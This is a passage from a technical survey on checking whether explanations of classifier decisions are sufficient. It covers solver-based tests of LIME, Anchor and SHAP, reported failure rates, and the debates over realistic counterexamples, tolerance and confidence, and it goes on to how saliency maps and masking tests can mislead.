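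Such results describe the worst case. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, stress that an NP-hard problem can still be solvable in practice. They cite studies in which better algorithms and hardware made solvers for one widely used type of optimisation problem between a thousand and a million times faster from the early 2000s onwards. They still regard scale as an important challenge.

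Much of the recent progress on trees comes from better encodings. The SMT encoding tests whether another class can score at least as high as the original one. Izza and colleagues replace this with an optimisation problem for each rival class, which finds the rival's largest possible lead over the original class while the named features stay fixed. If that lead is negative for every rival, the features are sufficient. A MaxSAT solver, which looks for the solution with the greatest total weight, can handle this problem and can stop as soon as it knows whether the lead is negative.

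The classifier assigns one iris, with a petal length of 1.4, to the species setosa. With only the petal length fixed, setosa scores 0.72284. Versicolor can reach at most 0.64125, so it trails by at least 0.08159. The third species, virginica, scores −0.41645 and is even further behind. Petal length alone is therefore sufficient for the decision. The same holds for every iris with a petal length below 2.45, because all those lengths fall into the same range.

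Izza and colleagues tested their encodings on public datasets with 4 to 64 features and up to 11 classes. For boosted trees, the MaxSAT encoding took 3.2 seconds per explanation on average and at most 42 seconds. The older SMT encoding averaged 16.7 seconds and took almost 25 minutes in the worst case. For random forests of 100 trees with simple majority voting, a solver that uses only yes-or-no logic averaged less than a second on 29 of 31 datasets, and 2.8 seconds on the slowest. Izza and colleagues also report that finding these guaranteed explanations was faster than running Anchor.

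Explanations that are found quickly can still be long. For the random forests, the average size of a minimal sufficient set ranged from one feature out of nine on a small logic problem to 36 out of 60 on sonar readings. Few people could use a list of 36 measurements, even if it was correct. A minimal change set for the same sonar model had seven features on average, so it may often be easier to say what would change an output than what guarantees it.

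As of 2026, Izza and colleagues recommend their approach for models with up to 100 trees per class and at most six levels of questions per tree. The encoding grows exponentially with tree depth and becomes unmanageable at around eight to ten levels with any solver. More trees and more classes also slow it down. In their experiments, larger models would not have been more accurate, so keeping a model small enough to check may sacrifice little accuracy on similar data. This is less certain for larger or more complex data. The same question arises for neural networks, but answering it requires other tools.

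### How often LIME, Anchor and SHAP failed

The 2019 experiment by Ignatiev and colleagues put this machinery to work on explanations from LIME and Anchor. They used five public datasets about people:

- Adult: whether somebody earns more than $50,000 a year
- Lending: whether a loan on the Lending Club website turns out bad
- Recidivism: whether a person released from prison in North Carolina reoffends
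- Compas: how likely a criminal defendant is to reoffend
- German: whether somebody is a good or bad credit risk.

For each dataset, they trained an XGBoost classifier on a random 80% of the records, with 50 trees per class and three levels of questions per tree. More or deeper trees did not make the classifiers much more accurate. They then explained the output for every distinct record with both tools, validated each explanation, and either repaired it or tried to refine it. Ignatiev added results for SHAP in 2020.

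Validation was fast, taking 0.05 to 0.17 seconds per explanation on four of the datasets and 1.33 seconds on German. Producing each explanation took LIME 0.28 to 0.64 seconds and Anchor 0.10 to 0.39 seconds. For models of this size, a provider could therefore check every explanation before showing it to anyone.

The table gives the percentage of optimistic explanations, followed by the percentage of pessimistic ones. The rest were realistic.

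| Dataset | Distinct records | LIME | Anchor | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 5,579 | 61.3 / 7.9 | 80.5 / 1.6 | 70.7 / 10.2 |
| Lending | 4,414 | 24.0 / 0.4 | 3.0 / 0.0 | 17.0 / 2.5 |
| Recidivism | 3,696 | 94.1 / 4.6 | 99.4 / 0.4 | 85.9 / 7.9 |
| Compas | 778 | 71.9 / 20.6 | 84.4 / 1.7 | 60.4 / 27.8 |
| German | 1,000 | 85.3 / 14.6 | 99.7 / 0.2 | 63.0 / 37.0 |

On every dataset except Lending, most explanations from all three tools had a counterexample. Across all 15,467 records, the share was about 61% for LIME, 64% for Anchor and 58% for SHAP. LIME had the lowest share of optimistic explanations on Adult, Anchor on Lending, and SHAP on the other three datasets. On German, only 0.1% of explanations from LIME and 0.1% from Anchor were realistic, and none from SHAP were.

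The size of the explanations partly accounts for Anchor's results. The next table shows the average number of features in Anchor's rules, in the minimal sufficient sets that XPlainer produced from them, and in the smallest sufficient sets it found.

| Dataset | Features in the data | Anchor's rule | Minimal sufficient set | Smallest sufficient set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 12 | 2.8 | 4.2 | 3.9 |
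| Lending | 9 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Recidivism | 15 | 3.3 | 6.0 | 5.5 |
| Compas | 11 | 2.2 | 4.4 | 3.6 |
| German | 21 | 2.2 | 9.0 | 6.3 |

Anchor's rules were far too short on German, where they averaged 2.2 features and none of the smallest sufficient sets had fewer than three. On Lending, one or two features usually determine the classifier's decision, so a short rule was enough and only 3% failed. Across the five datasets, the share of optimistic rules rises with the gap in length between Anchor's rules and the minimal sufficient sets. Five datasets are too few to establish a general law, but the pattern fits how Anchor selects rules. It looks for rules that cover as many inputs as possible, which favours short ones.

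When LIME's lists failed, they were long enough but contained the wrong features. Ignatiev and colleagues set the length of each list to the size of a minimal sufficient set that XPlainer had already found for the same record, a number an ordinary user would not know. Even with that help, LIME's list was insufficient for 61% to 94% of the records on four of the datasets. A user who asked for a shorter list would presumably have seen even more failures.

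LIME produced pessimistic explanations even though each had as many features as a minimal sufficient set. This is possible because minimal sufficient sets for the same record can differ in size. On German, the sets found by deletion had 9.0 features on average, while the smallest had 6.3 on average. A nine-feature list from LIME can therefore contain a smaller sufficient set, so some of its features can be dropped.

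SHAP's figures are harder to interpret because they depend on how many of the scored features count as the explanation, and Ignatiev's 2020 paper does not state how he chose that number. Counting more features makes an explanation less likely to be optimistic and more likely to be pessimistic. SHAP had more pessimistic explanations than the other two tools on every dataset, which could be due to longer explanations, a different ranking of features, or both. Its lower failure rates on Recidivism, Compas and German are therefore weak evidence that its rankings are better.

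The percentages have no sampling error in the usual sense, because the solver returned a definite result for every distinct record. But they describe only five trained models, all of the same type, and training on another random 80% of the records would have produced a slightly different model. LIME and Anchor also rely on random samples, so running them again could produce different explanations. The researchers tested rival tools against a standard that their own tool, XPlainer, was built to meet, and its explanations can't fail that standard unless the software has a fault. This matters when judging which tool is better, but anyone with the model can confirm the counterexamples by running it on them.

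A more serious limitation is that the experiment records only whether an explanation has a counterexample, not how many. A rule that fails for one input in a million counts the same as Anchor's rule for the pitviper, which fails for 29 of the 32 combinations it leaves open. Anchor's target was rules that hold for at least 95% of matching inputs, so a rule can meet that target and still be optimistic.

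For Recidivism, 99.4% of Anchor's rules had a counterexample, yet in the earlier experiment, students who had seen one Anchor rule predicted rearrest outputs almost perfectly. One reason both results can hold is that the students were tested on records from real data, while the solver could use any combination of values that the classifier accepts.

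## What counts as a counterexample

The high failure rates reported in 2019 come from searching every combination of feature values that the classifier accepts as input. How much these rates matter depends on which combinations should count as counterexamples.

### The objection from realism

Defenders of LIME and Anchor can object that a counterexample may show only that an explanation fails for an input that could never occur. They can argue that a solver accepts any input in the feature space as a counterexample, including many that never occur. The Adult data, for instance, record marital status and household relationship as separate features, so the feature space includes husbands who have never married. They can add that neither tool guarantees its explanations for such inputs, since LIME describes the classifier near one instance and Ribeiro and colleagues designed Anchor's rules to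 hold almost always.

The first premise follows from the definition of a sufficient set, and researchers who use solvers concede the second. In *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True*, Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues (2022), a group that includes all three researchers behind the 2019 experiment, acknowledge that a solver checks combinations that could never appear in practice. They add that this makes sufficient sets longer than necessary, because some features are included only to rule out impossible inputs.

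The third premise is also true, but it is a weaker defence of the tools than it seems. LIME and Anchor also run the classifier on invented inputs, and some of those are just as unrealistic. Yu and colleagues point out that these tools also ignore background knowledge, and that attackers can exploit their reliance on unusual inputs. Dismissing all unrealistic inputs therefore also casts doubt on the scores and rules that the tools derive from them.

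The objection also treats impossible and rare inputs alike. An unmarried husband is impossible, but a loan applicant with a recent default and an otherwise clean file is only unusual. An explanation that fails for unusual people will eventually mislead someone about a real case, which cannot happen if it fails only for impossible inputs.

### How often a rule holds

Anchor allows for rare exceptions by using probability. The precision of a rule A is the share of matching inputs that get the same output as the instance v:

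prec(A) = Pr( f(x) = f(v) | x matches A ), with x drawn from a distribution D.

Anchor's 95% threshold applies to this share, which the tool estimates from samples.

Precision depends on D, as the lender's scorecard shows. Suppose the lender explains an approval by the applicant's low debt and long credit history. Among applicants who match this explanation, the lender refuses only those with a recent default, whatever their savings. If D reflects past applicants, one in twenty of whom had a recent default, the explanation has a precision of 95% and meets Anchor's threshold. If D instead gives every combination of savings and recent default equal weight, the precision is 50%.

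Both figures are correct, but even the higher one can mislead. The explanation fails for every matching applicant with a recent default, so such an applicant would be wrong to think that she had a 95% chance of getting the loan.

Anchor's rule for the pitviper is a more extreme case. The classifier returns "reptile" for 3 of the 32 combinations that the rule leaves open, or 9.4%. This share is a poor guide to real animals, because half of the 32 combinations have feathers, half have six legs, and a quarter have both. Feathered animals have backbones and six-legged ones don't, which reduces the 32 combinations to 16 and raises the share to 18.75%. But that is the rule's precision only if the remaining combinations are equally common. The rule would always be right in a population of tortoises and always wrong in one of beetles, so its precision is undefined until the population is specified.

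In 2019, Narodytska, Shrotri and colleagues, in *Assessing Heuristic Machine Learning Explanations with Model Counting*, checked Anchor's precision estimates by counting inputs. They used binarized neural networks, whose weights and activations are all −1 or 1, because a logical formula can represent such a network exactly. For each rule, they combined the network, the rule and the permitted inputs in one formula, whose solutions are the inputs that match the rule. The precision is then

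number of solutions with the same output as the instance ÷ number of all solutions.

Exact counting is impractical even for small networks, so the researchers used ApproxMC3, a program that estimates the number of solutions. It guarantees only that an estimate is within a factor of 1.8 of the true count at least 80% of the time. Earlier tests found errors of about 4%, and their own preliminary tests showed similar accuracy.

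They trained one network on each of the Adult, Lending and Recidivism datasets and obtained Anchor's rules for 300 random test inputs per dataset. Anchor's reported precision averaged about 0.99 on all three. The table shows the average gap between Anchor's figure and the counted precision, first over all matching inputs and then over those near the instance. An input is near if it differs from the instance in at most half of the features that the rule doesn't mention.

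| Dataset | Gap, all matching inputs | Gap, inputs near the instance |
|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.34 | 0.20 |
| Lending | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| Recidivism | 0.25 | 0.21 |

The rules held for about two thirds of all matching inputs on Adult, three quarters on Recidivism and a little under nine tenths on Lending. Counting only nearby inputs raised this share most on Adult and hardly at all on Recidivism. This weakens the defence that the rules are accurate near the instance, although "near" is defined loosely here. With a three-condition rule on Adult's twelve features, four of the other nine can change, whereas researchers working with images usually allow only a small change in each pixel.

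Narodytska and colleagues conclude that Anchor's estimates tend to be too optimistic, but their comparison doesn't separate two possible causes. Anchor bases its samples on the training data, whereas the count weights every permitted input equally. Some of the gap could therefore come from poor estimates, and some from measuring precision over a different population. The scorecard explanation, for example, is right 95% of the time in one population and 50% in the other.

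### Sufficient sets that allow exceptions

Izza, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations*, ran an experiment that helps to separate these causes. They were testing a relaxed kind of sufficient set, which has to satisfy

Pr( f(x) = f(v) | xᵢ = vᵢ for every i ∈ S ) ≥ δ.

This is Anchor's precision requirement with δ as the threshold, except that the researchers calculate the probability exactly and treat all inputs as equally likely.

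In one example, a decision tree has three features, and features 1 and 3 form a minimal sufficient set for the instance being explained. If only feature 3 keeps its value, 16 inputs match and 15 of them get the same output as the instance, so feature 3 alone has a precision of 93.75% and passes a threshold of 93%. The remaining input is still a counterexample because it has the same value for feature 3 but gets a different output. Feature 3 therefore does not strictly suffice for the decision, and the shorter explanation is optimistic.

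The researchers trained decision trees on seven public datasets and explained up to 500 instances from each. They ran Anchor twice with its usual precision target of 95%, once with the original training data and once with uniform samples, in which every combination of values is equally likely. They measured the precision of all explanations over uniformly distributed inputs. The table gives the average precision in per cent, followed by the average number of features. The last column shows their own sets at δ = 0.95.

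| Dataset | Anchor, training data | Anchor, uniform samples | Probabilistic sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 76.8 / 7.0 | 93.7 / 10.0 | 98.6 / 6.3 |
| Dermatology | 32.9 / 4.8 | 87.2 / 13.1 | 99.7 / 4.1 |
| Chess endings | 69.4 / 7.9 | 97.3 / 3.6 | 98.1 / 4.0 |
| Letter | 71.3 / 13.2 | 66.3 / 13.7 | 99.5 / 8.0 |
| Soybean | 33.6 / 8.6 | 75.0 / 19.2 | 99.8 / 6.4 |
| Spambase | 63.3 / 6.3 | 65.3 / 28.0 | 96.5 / 3.8 |
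| Texture | 32.2 / 16.5 | 31.6 / 17.5 | 99.4 / 5.4 |

The input distribution explains much of Anchor's shortfall from about 95% precision on some datasets, but little or none of it on others. Uniform sampling raised precision to about 95% on the chess data and almost that high on Adult, and it closed most of the gap on dermatology and soybean. It made almost no difference on spambase and texture, and precision fell on letter.

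We can't tell from these results exactly how much of the 2019 gaps came from the distribution, because the models were different and Adult is the only dataset the two studies share. On Adult, switching to uniform samples removed more than nine tenths of the shortfall below 95%, which suggests that the distribution caused most of the large 2019 gap there.

The probabilistic sets were more precise than Anchor's rules on every dataset, but they had two advantages. The researchers calculated the sets from the tree itself, whereas Anchor can only run the classifier, and optimised them for the same distribution used in the test. On the chess data with uniform samples, Anchor did nearly as well with slightly shorter rules. On the texture data it did much worse, and more than 80% of the features in its rules were ones the tree had not checked for the instance being explained.

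Allowing exceptions often shortens explanations only slightly, even though shorter explanations are the goal. On six of the seven trees, lowering the threshold from 100% to 95% saved less than one feature on average, but on spambase it cut the average from 7.5 features to 3.8. The savings were larger for some naive Bayes classifiers. On a mushroom dataset, for example, the average fell from 10.7 features to 5.1.

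Allowing exceptions also makes it harder to tell whether a set is minimal. Dropping each feature in turn is no longer a reliable test, because adding a feature can lower the precision, as in the switch classifier. A set can pass this test and still contain a smaller set that meets the threshold. Izza and colleagues found this was rare in practice. At thresholds of 95% and 90%, at least 96% of the sets they computed this way for each tree were minimal.

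None of this answers the objection from realism, because a uniform distribution gives an unmarried husband the same weight as a married one. Izza and colleagues acknowledge that methods of this kind ignore the real distribution because it is not readily available. A percentage calculated this way measures how common exceptions are in the feature space, and they can be much more or less common among applicants.

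### Rules that exclude impossible inputs

Another approach is to keep the search exhaustive but tell the solver which inputs are impossible. If B stands for the background knowledge, written as constraints, the query becomes

E ∧ M ∧ B ∧ ¬π.

A counterexample now also has to satisfy B. For the Adult data, B could include the rule that a husband is married.

Yu and colleagues show the effect on a small classifier that predicts whether somebody earns at least $50,000. It answers no for men recorded as neither married nor a husband, and yes for everyone else, so a separated man recorded as "not in family" gets a no. The explanation "he is male and not in a family" is optimistic because a married man with the same two entries would get a yes. Adding the rule that every man who is not in a family is separated excludes this counterexample and makes the two features sufficient.

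The same rule makes it harder to change the output. Changing the man's marital status to "married" would be enough without the rule, but with it his relationship has to change too, because the rule doesn't allow a married man outside a family. Yu and colleagues proved that background knowledge allows shorter sufficient sets and tends to require larger change sets. For boosted trees on Adult, the smallest sufficient sets shrank from 5.0 features to 2.8 on average, while the smallest change sets grew from 1.1 to 2.1.

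The researchers used a program to extract their rules from the training data. It leaves out the outcome column, picks a value of one feature, such as "married", and searches for short combinations of other features' values that never occur without it. It repeats this search for every other feature value. The resulting if-then rules have no exceptions in the training data.

The experiments used 62 versions of 24 public datasets. Versions of the same dataset differed in how finely they divided numbers into ranges. A decision list (a series of if-then rules applied in order), boosted trees and a binarized neural network were trained on each version. The table shows the average percentage of explanations that were sufficient, first without background knowledge and then with it.

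| Tool | Decision lists | Boosted trees | Binarized networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 6.1 → 31.1 | 38.3 → 60.6 | 8.2 → 47.9 |
| SHAP | 49.5 → 91.7 | 72.9 → 93.8 | 58.9 → 95.0 |
| Anchor | 24.0 → 73.9 | 13.9 → 73.0 | 6.6 → 70.1 |

The rules removed about two thirds of Anchor's failures, more than three quarters of SHAP's, and fewer than half of LIME's. Most of Anchor's and SHAP's failures in this study therefore depended on unrealistic counterexamples. Even with the rules, more than a quarter of Anchor's explanations had a counterexample, but Anchor's 95% target allows an explanation to have some.

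For SHAP and LIME, the researchers included in the explanation every feature whose score supported the output, however small the score. This can make an explanation very long and so more likely to be sufficient. Most of the sufficient explanations from all three tools contained features that could be dropped, so SHAP's lead in the table doesn't show that a short list of its top features would be sufficient.

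The new percentages can be too high or too low. Some of the remaining counterexamples may be impossible for reasons that no short rule captures, and a rule that holds throughout the data may still have exceptions in the world. The rule that every man outside a family is separated comes from an example table of six people, only one of whom was recorded as "not in family". A married man who lives apart from his wife could break this rule, but the rule excludes him as a counterexample.

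Mined rules are usually more reliable than this, but there are many of them. On average, each dataset produced almost 2,000 short rules, and each rule held for about 99% of new records. If those averages applied to a single dataset, a new record would break more than a dozen rules on average, though a few unusual records might account for most of the violations. The solver treats a record as impossible if it breaks even one rule. The people excluded this way are likely to be unusual, and explanations fail most often for them. Yu and colleagues suggest testing the rules on further data and discarding those that are not accurate enough.

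Background knowledge can also make an explanation harder to understand. For example, a classifier might return 1 when at least two of three yes-or-no features are 1. For an instance in which only the first two are 1, those two features are the only minimal sufficient set without background knowledge. But if both are known to be 1 whenever the third is 0, the third feature is sufficient on its own. The explanation "the output is 1 because the third feature is 0" is then formally correct, even though a 0 counts against that output, but it describes the data as much as the classifier.

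A partial remedy is to show which rules an explanation depends on. Yu and colleagues find them by removing rules one at a time and checking whether the explanation is still sufficient. A reader can then accept an explanation that relies on "husbands are married" but has good reason to object to one that relies on "men outside a family are separated".

### Checking only recorded cases

The search can also be limited to a list of recorded inputs, as nuSHAP does for complex models. For a sample D, a set S is then sufficient when

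for all x ∈ D: if xᵢ = vᵢ for every feature i ∈ S, then f(x) = f(v).

Létoffé and colleagues call such explanations model-agnostic, because checking them requires only a list of inputs and outputs. The inputs can come from the training data or be generated by a tool such as LIME. Checking an explanation takes one pass through the list, however complex the classifier is.

Their two-feature model shows the risk of testing sufficiency on a sample. For the instance (1,1), the output is 1 and feature 1 is the only minimal sufficient set. Suppose the sample contains (1,1), (1,0) and (0,0), with outputs of 1, 1 and −1/2. Only the instance itself has a 1 for feature 2, so feature 2 passes the test and counts as a minimal sufficient set. But the missing input, (0,1), also has a 1 for feature 2 and its output is 3/2, so feature 2 does not suffice for an output of 1.

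Testing an explanation on a sample of records can only err in the explanation's favour, because adding records can reveal a counterexample but never remove one. A smaller sample therefore lets more explanations pass. The problem grows with the number of features, because a few values are often enough to single out one record. An explanation that matches only the applicant passes automatically, which is no evidence that it holds for anyone else. A provider who uses this test should therefore state how many other records matched.

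Nobody can dismiss a counterexample from a sample of real cases as unrealistic. The toad that refutes Anchor's rule for the pitviper, for example, is in the same dataset as the pitviper. Such a counterexample also remains valid under background rules mined from the same records, because every record satisfies those rules. Searching the records first is therefore worthwhile even for someone who has a solver.

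### Which changes in the output matter

A counterexample must also have a different output, and people can disagree about what counts as different. The Zoo classifier treats "reptile" and "amphibian" as different outputs, so an explanation of the pitviper's class needs six features. An explanation of only why the pitviper is not a mammal needs just one feature, the absence of milk, because the classifier always scores an animal that gives no milk higher as a reptile than as a mammal.

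For a model that returns a number, such as a price or a risk estimate, requiring exactly the same output is usually too strict. Almost any feature can change a price by a cent, and a sufficient set would have to include them all. Létoffé and colleagues therefore treat two outputs as similar when

| f(x) − f(v) | ≤ δ.

Here δ is a tolerance in the units of the output, not a probability. An input is a counterexample only if its output differs by more than δ. In the two-feature model, the choice of δ changes the explanation completely.

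| Tolerance | Minimal sufficient sets for (1,1) |
|---|---|
| δ below 1/2 | Feature 1 |
| δ from 1/2 to just under 3/2 | Feature 1; feature 2 |
| δ of 3/2 or more | The empty set |

With the largest tolerance, all outputs count as similar and there is nothing left to explain. The middle row affects the case against SHAP, which gave feature 1 a score of zero and feature 2 all the credit. With a tolerance of 1/2, feature 2 is a sufficient reason by itself, so a top-1 list that names it is realistic, but the score of zero for feature 1 is still misleading. Létoffé and colleagues use an exact match for this model and a tolerance below 1/4 for a related one with continuous values. These choices are reasonable, but nothing in the model determines them, so anyone who calls an explanation of a numerical output sufficient should also state the tolerance.

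With classes, the strict definition can be too lenient. Many classifiers also report how confident they are, and a sufficient set guarantees only the class. Chagas, Cavalcante and Rocha (2026), in *Beyond Explaining Predictions*, study this problem in boosted trees that choose between two classes. The trees' scores add up to a total S, and the classifier returns the positive class if S is at least zero. The confidence in the positive class is

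p = 1 / (1 + e^(−S)).

In one example, two trees give an iris scores of −3 and −2. The total of −5 means that the classifier is 99.3% confident that the flower is a setosa, the negative class. A sufficient set for this output guarantees only that the total stays below zero, so it could also cover a flower with a total of −0.1 and a confidence of only 52.5%. A reader who sees the same explanation for both flowers might assume that both outputs are equally certain.

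Chagas and colleagues define the minimum confidence threshold of an explanation as the lowest confidence among all inputs that match it. A solver finds it by optimisation, searching for the matching input with the weakest score. They also compute explanations that guarantee a confidence chosen by the user. The procedure again drops features one at a time, but it keeps any feature whose removal could let the confidence fall below the chosen level. For example, guaranteeing 90% confidence for setosa requires a total of about −2.2 or lower.

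They report that ordinary sufficient sets often guarantee much less confidence than the classifier has in the instance itself, and that their own sets guarantee more while being only modestly longer. Their method still searches exhaustively, so the matching input with the lowest confidence may be as unrealistic as any other counterexample. The guaranteed minimum could therefore be far below the confidence for any case that actually occurs.

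A stronger guarantee can help someone choose between sufficient explanations, as the pitviper example shows. The pitviper's reptile score is 0.0827 higher than that of the next class. Both of its minimal sufficient sets guarantee the class, but the set that includes the tail allows this lead to fall to 0.0092, while the set that includes venom keeps it at 0.0211 or more. Someone who cares about the size of the lead therefore has a reason to prefer the set with venom, although the strict definition gives no reason to prefer either. Including both features guarantees the full lead with only one more feature.

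### Matching the test to the claim

Each of these tests suits a different claim, and many disputes over failure rates come from testing one claim by the standard of another.

| What the provider claims | What to test | What refutes the claim |
|---|---|---|
| The features guarantee the output | Every input the classifier accepts | Any counterexample |
| They guarantee it for every possible person | Inputs that satisfy published background rules | A counterexample that satisfies the rules |
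| No recorded case contradicts them | The records | One contrary record |
| They are enough in 95% of cases | A named population | More than 5% exceptions |
| They guarantee the output with 90% confidence | Every input the classifier accepts | A matching input with another output or lower confidence |
| They contributed most to the score | The formula behind the score | An error in the calculation |

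By this standard, the 2019 failure rates refute only the first claim. Ribeiro and colleagues made the fourth claim for Anchor, and those rates do not show how often its rules fail for real people. The later results support part of the realism objection, since background rules removed most of the failures of SHAP and Anchor. A failure rate of 80% does not mean that four out of five readers will be misled.

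The formal researchers are right that the weaker claims need evidence too. The counts did not confirm Anchor's reported precision of about 0.99, and on several datasets Anchor still fell well short of its target precision when its samples matched the test distribution. A defender who appeals to realistic inputs also has to define which inputs are realistic, and the published tools rarely include such a definition.

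A guarantee over the whole feature space is worth its extra length when somebody will act on the explanation without checking further, or when people can choose their inputs to exploit a gap. For most loan applicants, a claim about a specific population would be more useful, if it includes the exceptions. For example, a lender could say, "Of past applicants with low debt and a long credit history, 95% got the loan, and those refused had a recent default." This is longer than a list of two features, but anyone with the lender's records can check it, and an applicant with a recent default can see that it doesn't promise her a loan.

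## Saliency maps and the pixels they leave out

An image usually has far more features than a loan application. Even a small photograph of 32 by 32 pixels has 1,024 of them. A saliency map shows the high-scoring pixels as bright and the rest as dark. A viewer who takes the bright region as the reason for the output assumes that the dark pixels could change without changing the output.

### Why a deciding pixel can stay dark

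The saliency maps of Simonyan and colleagues score each pixel by the derivative of the class score, but a pixel can decide the output and still have a derivative of zero. Take the function

f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x).

The function f rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, even though lowering x to 0 takes f from 1 to 0. This flattening, called saturation, happens when there is more than enough evidence for an output, so slightly less of it makes no difference.

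A second pixel shows what saturation does to a map. Suppose that x and z can each take any value from 0 to 2, and that a classifier answers "yes" when the score

g(x, z) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x) + 0.1z

is at least 0.5. For the instance x = 2 and z = 1, the score is 1.1 and the answer is yes. The derivative is 0 for x and 0.1 for z, so the map shows z bright and x dark. But x alone is sufficient, since the score never falls below 1 while x is 2. Keeping z and lowering x to 0 brings the score down to 0.1 and the answer to no. The top-1 list from this map is therefore optimistic, and the only minimal sufficient set is the pixel that the map leaves dark.

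Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in 2017, is meant to avoid this by averaging the gradient along a straight path from a baseline image to the instance, then multiplying each pixel's average by the change in its value. The scores add up to the difference in output between the baseline and the instance. With a black baseline, where both pixels are 0, x scores 1 and z scores 0.1, which is the right order. With a grey baseline, where both pixels are 1, both score zero because the output doesn't change along the path. A pixel that has the same value in the baseline and the instance also always scores zero, so with a black baseline the method can't highlight a black pixel, even if the absence of ink there distinguishes a 3 from an 8.

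Layer-wise relevance propagation passes the output score back through the network without using derivatives, giving each neuron a share in proportion to its contribution. Its basic rule doesn't solve the saturation problem. In the example, the term max(0, 1 − x) contributes 0, so x again scores zero and most of the relevance goes to the constant 1.

Even without saturation, neither method identifies which pixels are sufficient for the decision. Suppose pixels a and b range from 0 to 1, and a classifier outputs "yes" when 3a + 2b is at least 4. When both pixels are 1, integrated gradients from a black baseline and relevance propagation both assign a score of 3 to a and 2 to b. These are fair shares of the total, but a alone is insufficient because the total drops to 3 when b is 0. Integrated gradients uses a single path from the baseline to the instance, and relevance propagation uses a single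 run of the network, but sufficiency depends on every value the omitted pixels could take.

### Keeping the top pixels and filling in the rest

Researchers usually give a map the same confidence test as a top-k list, keeping the brightest pixels and filling in the rest. Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, describe this as a common way to get a prediction from a set of feature scores, which doesn't supply one by itself. If S contains the top k pixels and c is the class of the instance v, the test measures

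drop in confidence = f_c(v) − f_c(v_S),

where f_c is the classifier's confidence in class c, and v_S is the image with its original values in S and a fill, such as black, everywhere else.

If the score g takes the place of confidence, the example with x and z shows why a small drop is weak evidence of sufficiency. The map's top pixel is z, so the test keeps z and fills in x. With a grey fill of 1, the score stays at 1.1 and the drop is zero, a perfect result. With a black fill of 0, the score falls by 1 and the answer changes. The grey fill missed this counterexample because it happened to give x a value high enough to keep the answer the same. A real image has many more fills that a test can miss. If a test keeps 100 of the 784 pixels in a 28 by 28 image, and each of the others can take 256 shades of grey, the number of possible fills has more than 1,600 digits.

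Covering pixels with black also cannot test whether they matter if they are already black. Medical scans often have large black areas, and covering these leaves the input unchanged.

The fill can also change the output for reasons largely unrelated to the missing information. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* describes a network that correctly found a tumour in a brain scan. When the researchers blacked out patches irrelevant to the diagnosis, the output changed to "healthy", although the tumour was still in view. The network had learned from complete scans, and a scan with black squares resembles none of them. Masking systematically pushed the outputs towards "healthy", even when the researchers spared the central patches, where a tumour was most likely to be.

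They call this missingness bias and measure it by comparing how often the classifier returns each class before and after masking:

bias = Σ q_c ln(q_c / p_c),

where p_c is the share of original images that get class c, q_c is the share of masked images that get it, and the sum runs over all classes. If half of the original scans got "tumour" and only a tenth of the masked ones did, for example, the bias would be about 0.37. If masking left the shares unchanged, it would be 0.

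This bias can distort the test in both directions. A list that includes the whole tumour may fail because the black squares push the output towards "healthy". For a scan that the network calls healthy, the black squares push the output towards the original answer, so almost any list may pass.

One remedy is to fill the masked pixels with something more realistic, such as the average colour of the dataset or content that a second model generates. The researchers tried average values for images and found the results inconsistent across datasets. Their own remedy, MCal, leaves the network unchanged and adds a linear correction to its output scores. They train the correction on pairs of masked and original inputs so that the masked input gets the class the network gave the original. For a classifier with four classes, the correction has only 20 parameters, and training it took at most five seconds.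 With the correction, the top features from LIME and SHAP showed smaller drops in confidence on the brain scans.

That improvement is hard to interpret as evidence of sufficiency. MCal is trained to restore the original output after masking, so we would expect somewhat smaller drops whichever features remain. The explanation also describes the corrected classifier, so a hospital that uses the uncorrected one would need a separate test. Most importantly, the corrected test still fills the masked pixels in only one way, so it doesn't show whether the decision would hold under other fills.

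Under the strict definition, the blacked-out scan is a counterexample to any explanation that names only patches that are still visible. A radiologist would probably dismiss it as an image that no scanner produces.

### Pixels that suffice for the model and mean nothing to people

Some methods use the fill test to choose the pixels as well as to check them. *What made you do this?* (Carter, Mueller and colleagues, 2019) proposed one that looks for sufficient input subsets (SIS). The method masks features one at a time, always choosing the one whose loss reduces the classifier's confidence least. It then restores features in reverse order until the confidence reaches a chosen threshold. The restored features are the explanation, and they are guaranteed to pass the fill test, at least with the fill that the method used.

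Two years later, in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter and colleagues applied this idea to photographs. On CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel photographs of ten kinds of object, networks still classified images confidently with 95% of the pixels masked. People could not recognise anything meaningful in the remaining pixels, about 51 of 1,024. On ImageNet, a much larger collection, pixels near the border of the image could be enough. The researchers named this overinterpretation, because patterns that look like nonsense to a person serve as strong evidence for a class in the network.

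This is a different failure from optimism. The few pixels shown are sufficient for the classifier's decision, at least with the chosen fill. The problem is what the classifier has learned to rely on, as with the Zoo classifier that recognised a reptile without checking for scales.

Carter and colleagues also found that such remnants alone were enough for high accuracy on test images. They concluded that the patterns are real regularities in these collections, which explains how a network can score well on a benchmark while ignoring the object. However, the method chooses pixels using a network that is given the whole image, so the positions of the surviving pixels can carry information about the class. A classifier trained on the remnants could learn to use those positions as well as the colours.

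This problem can be easy to miss when the map concentrates on the object. People tend to trust a heat map that highlights the dog in a photograph of a dog, but the network might have given the same output for a few pixels of lawn alone.

### Sufficiency within a small region

For neural networks on images, proving that a set of pixels is enough whatever the fill is usually too hard, so researchers have reduced the claim. They allow each omitted pixel to change by no more than a small amount ε (epsilon). A set S is sufficient within this region when

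for all x: if xᵢ = vᵢ for every pixel i ∈ S, and |xᵢ − vᵢ| ≤ ε for every other pixel, then f(x) = f(v).

A neural-network verifier can check this claim, given the network and the permitted range of each pixel. Exact verifiers, like the solvers used for trees, either find a counterexample within those ranges or prove that none exists. Faster verifiers calculate a range for each class that is guaranteed to contain its score, then compare the classes' ranges.

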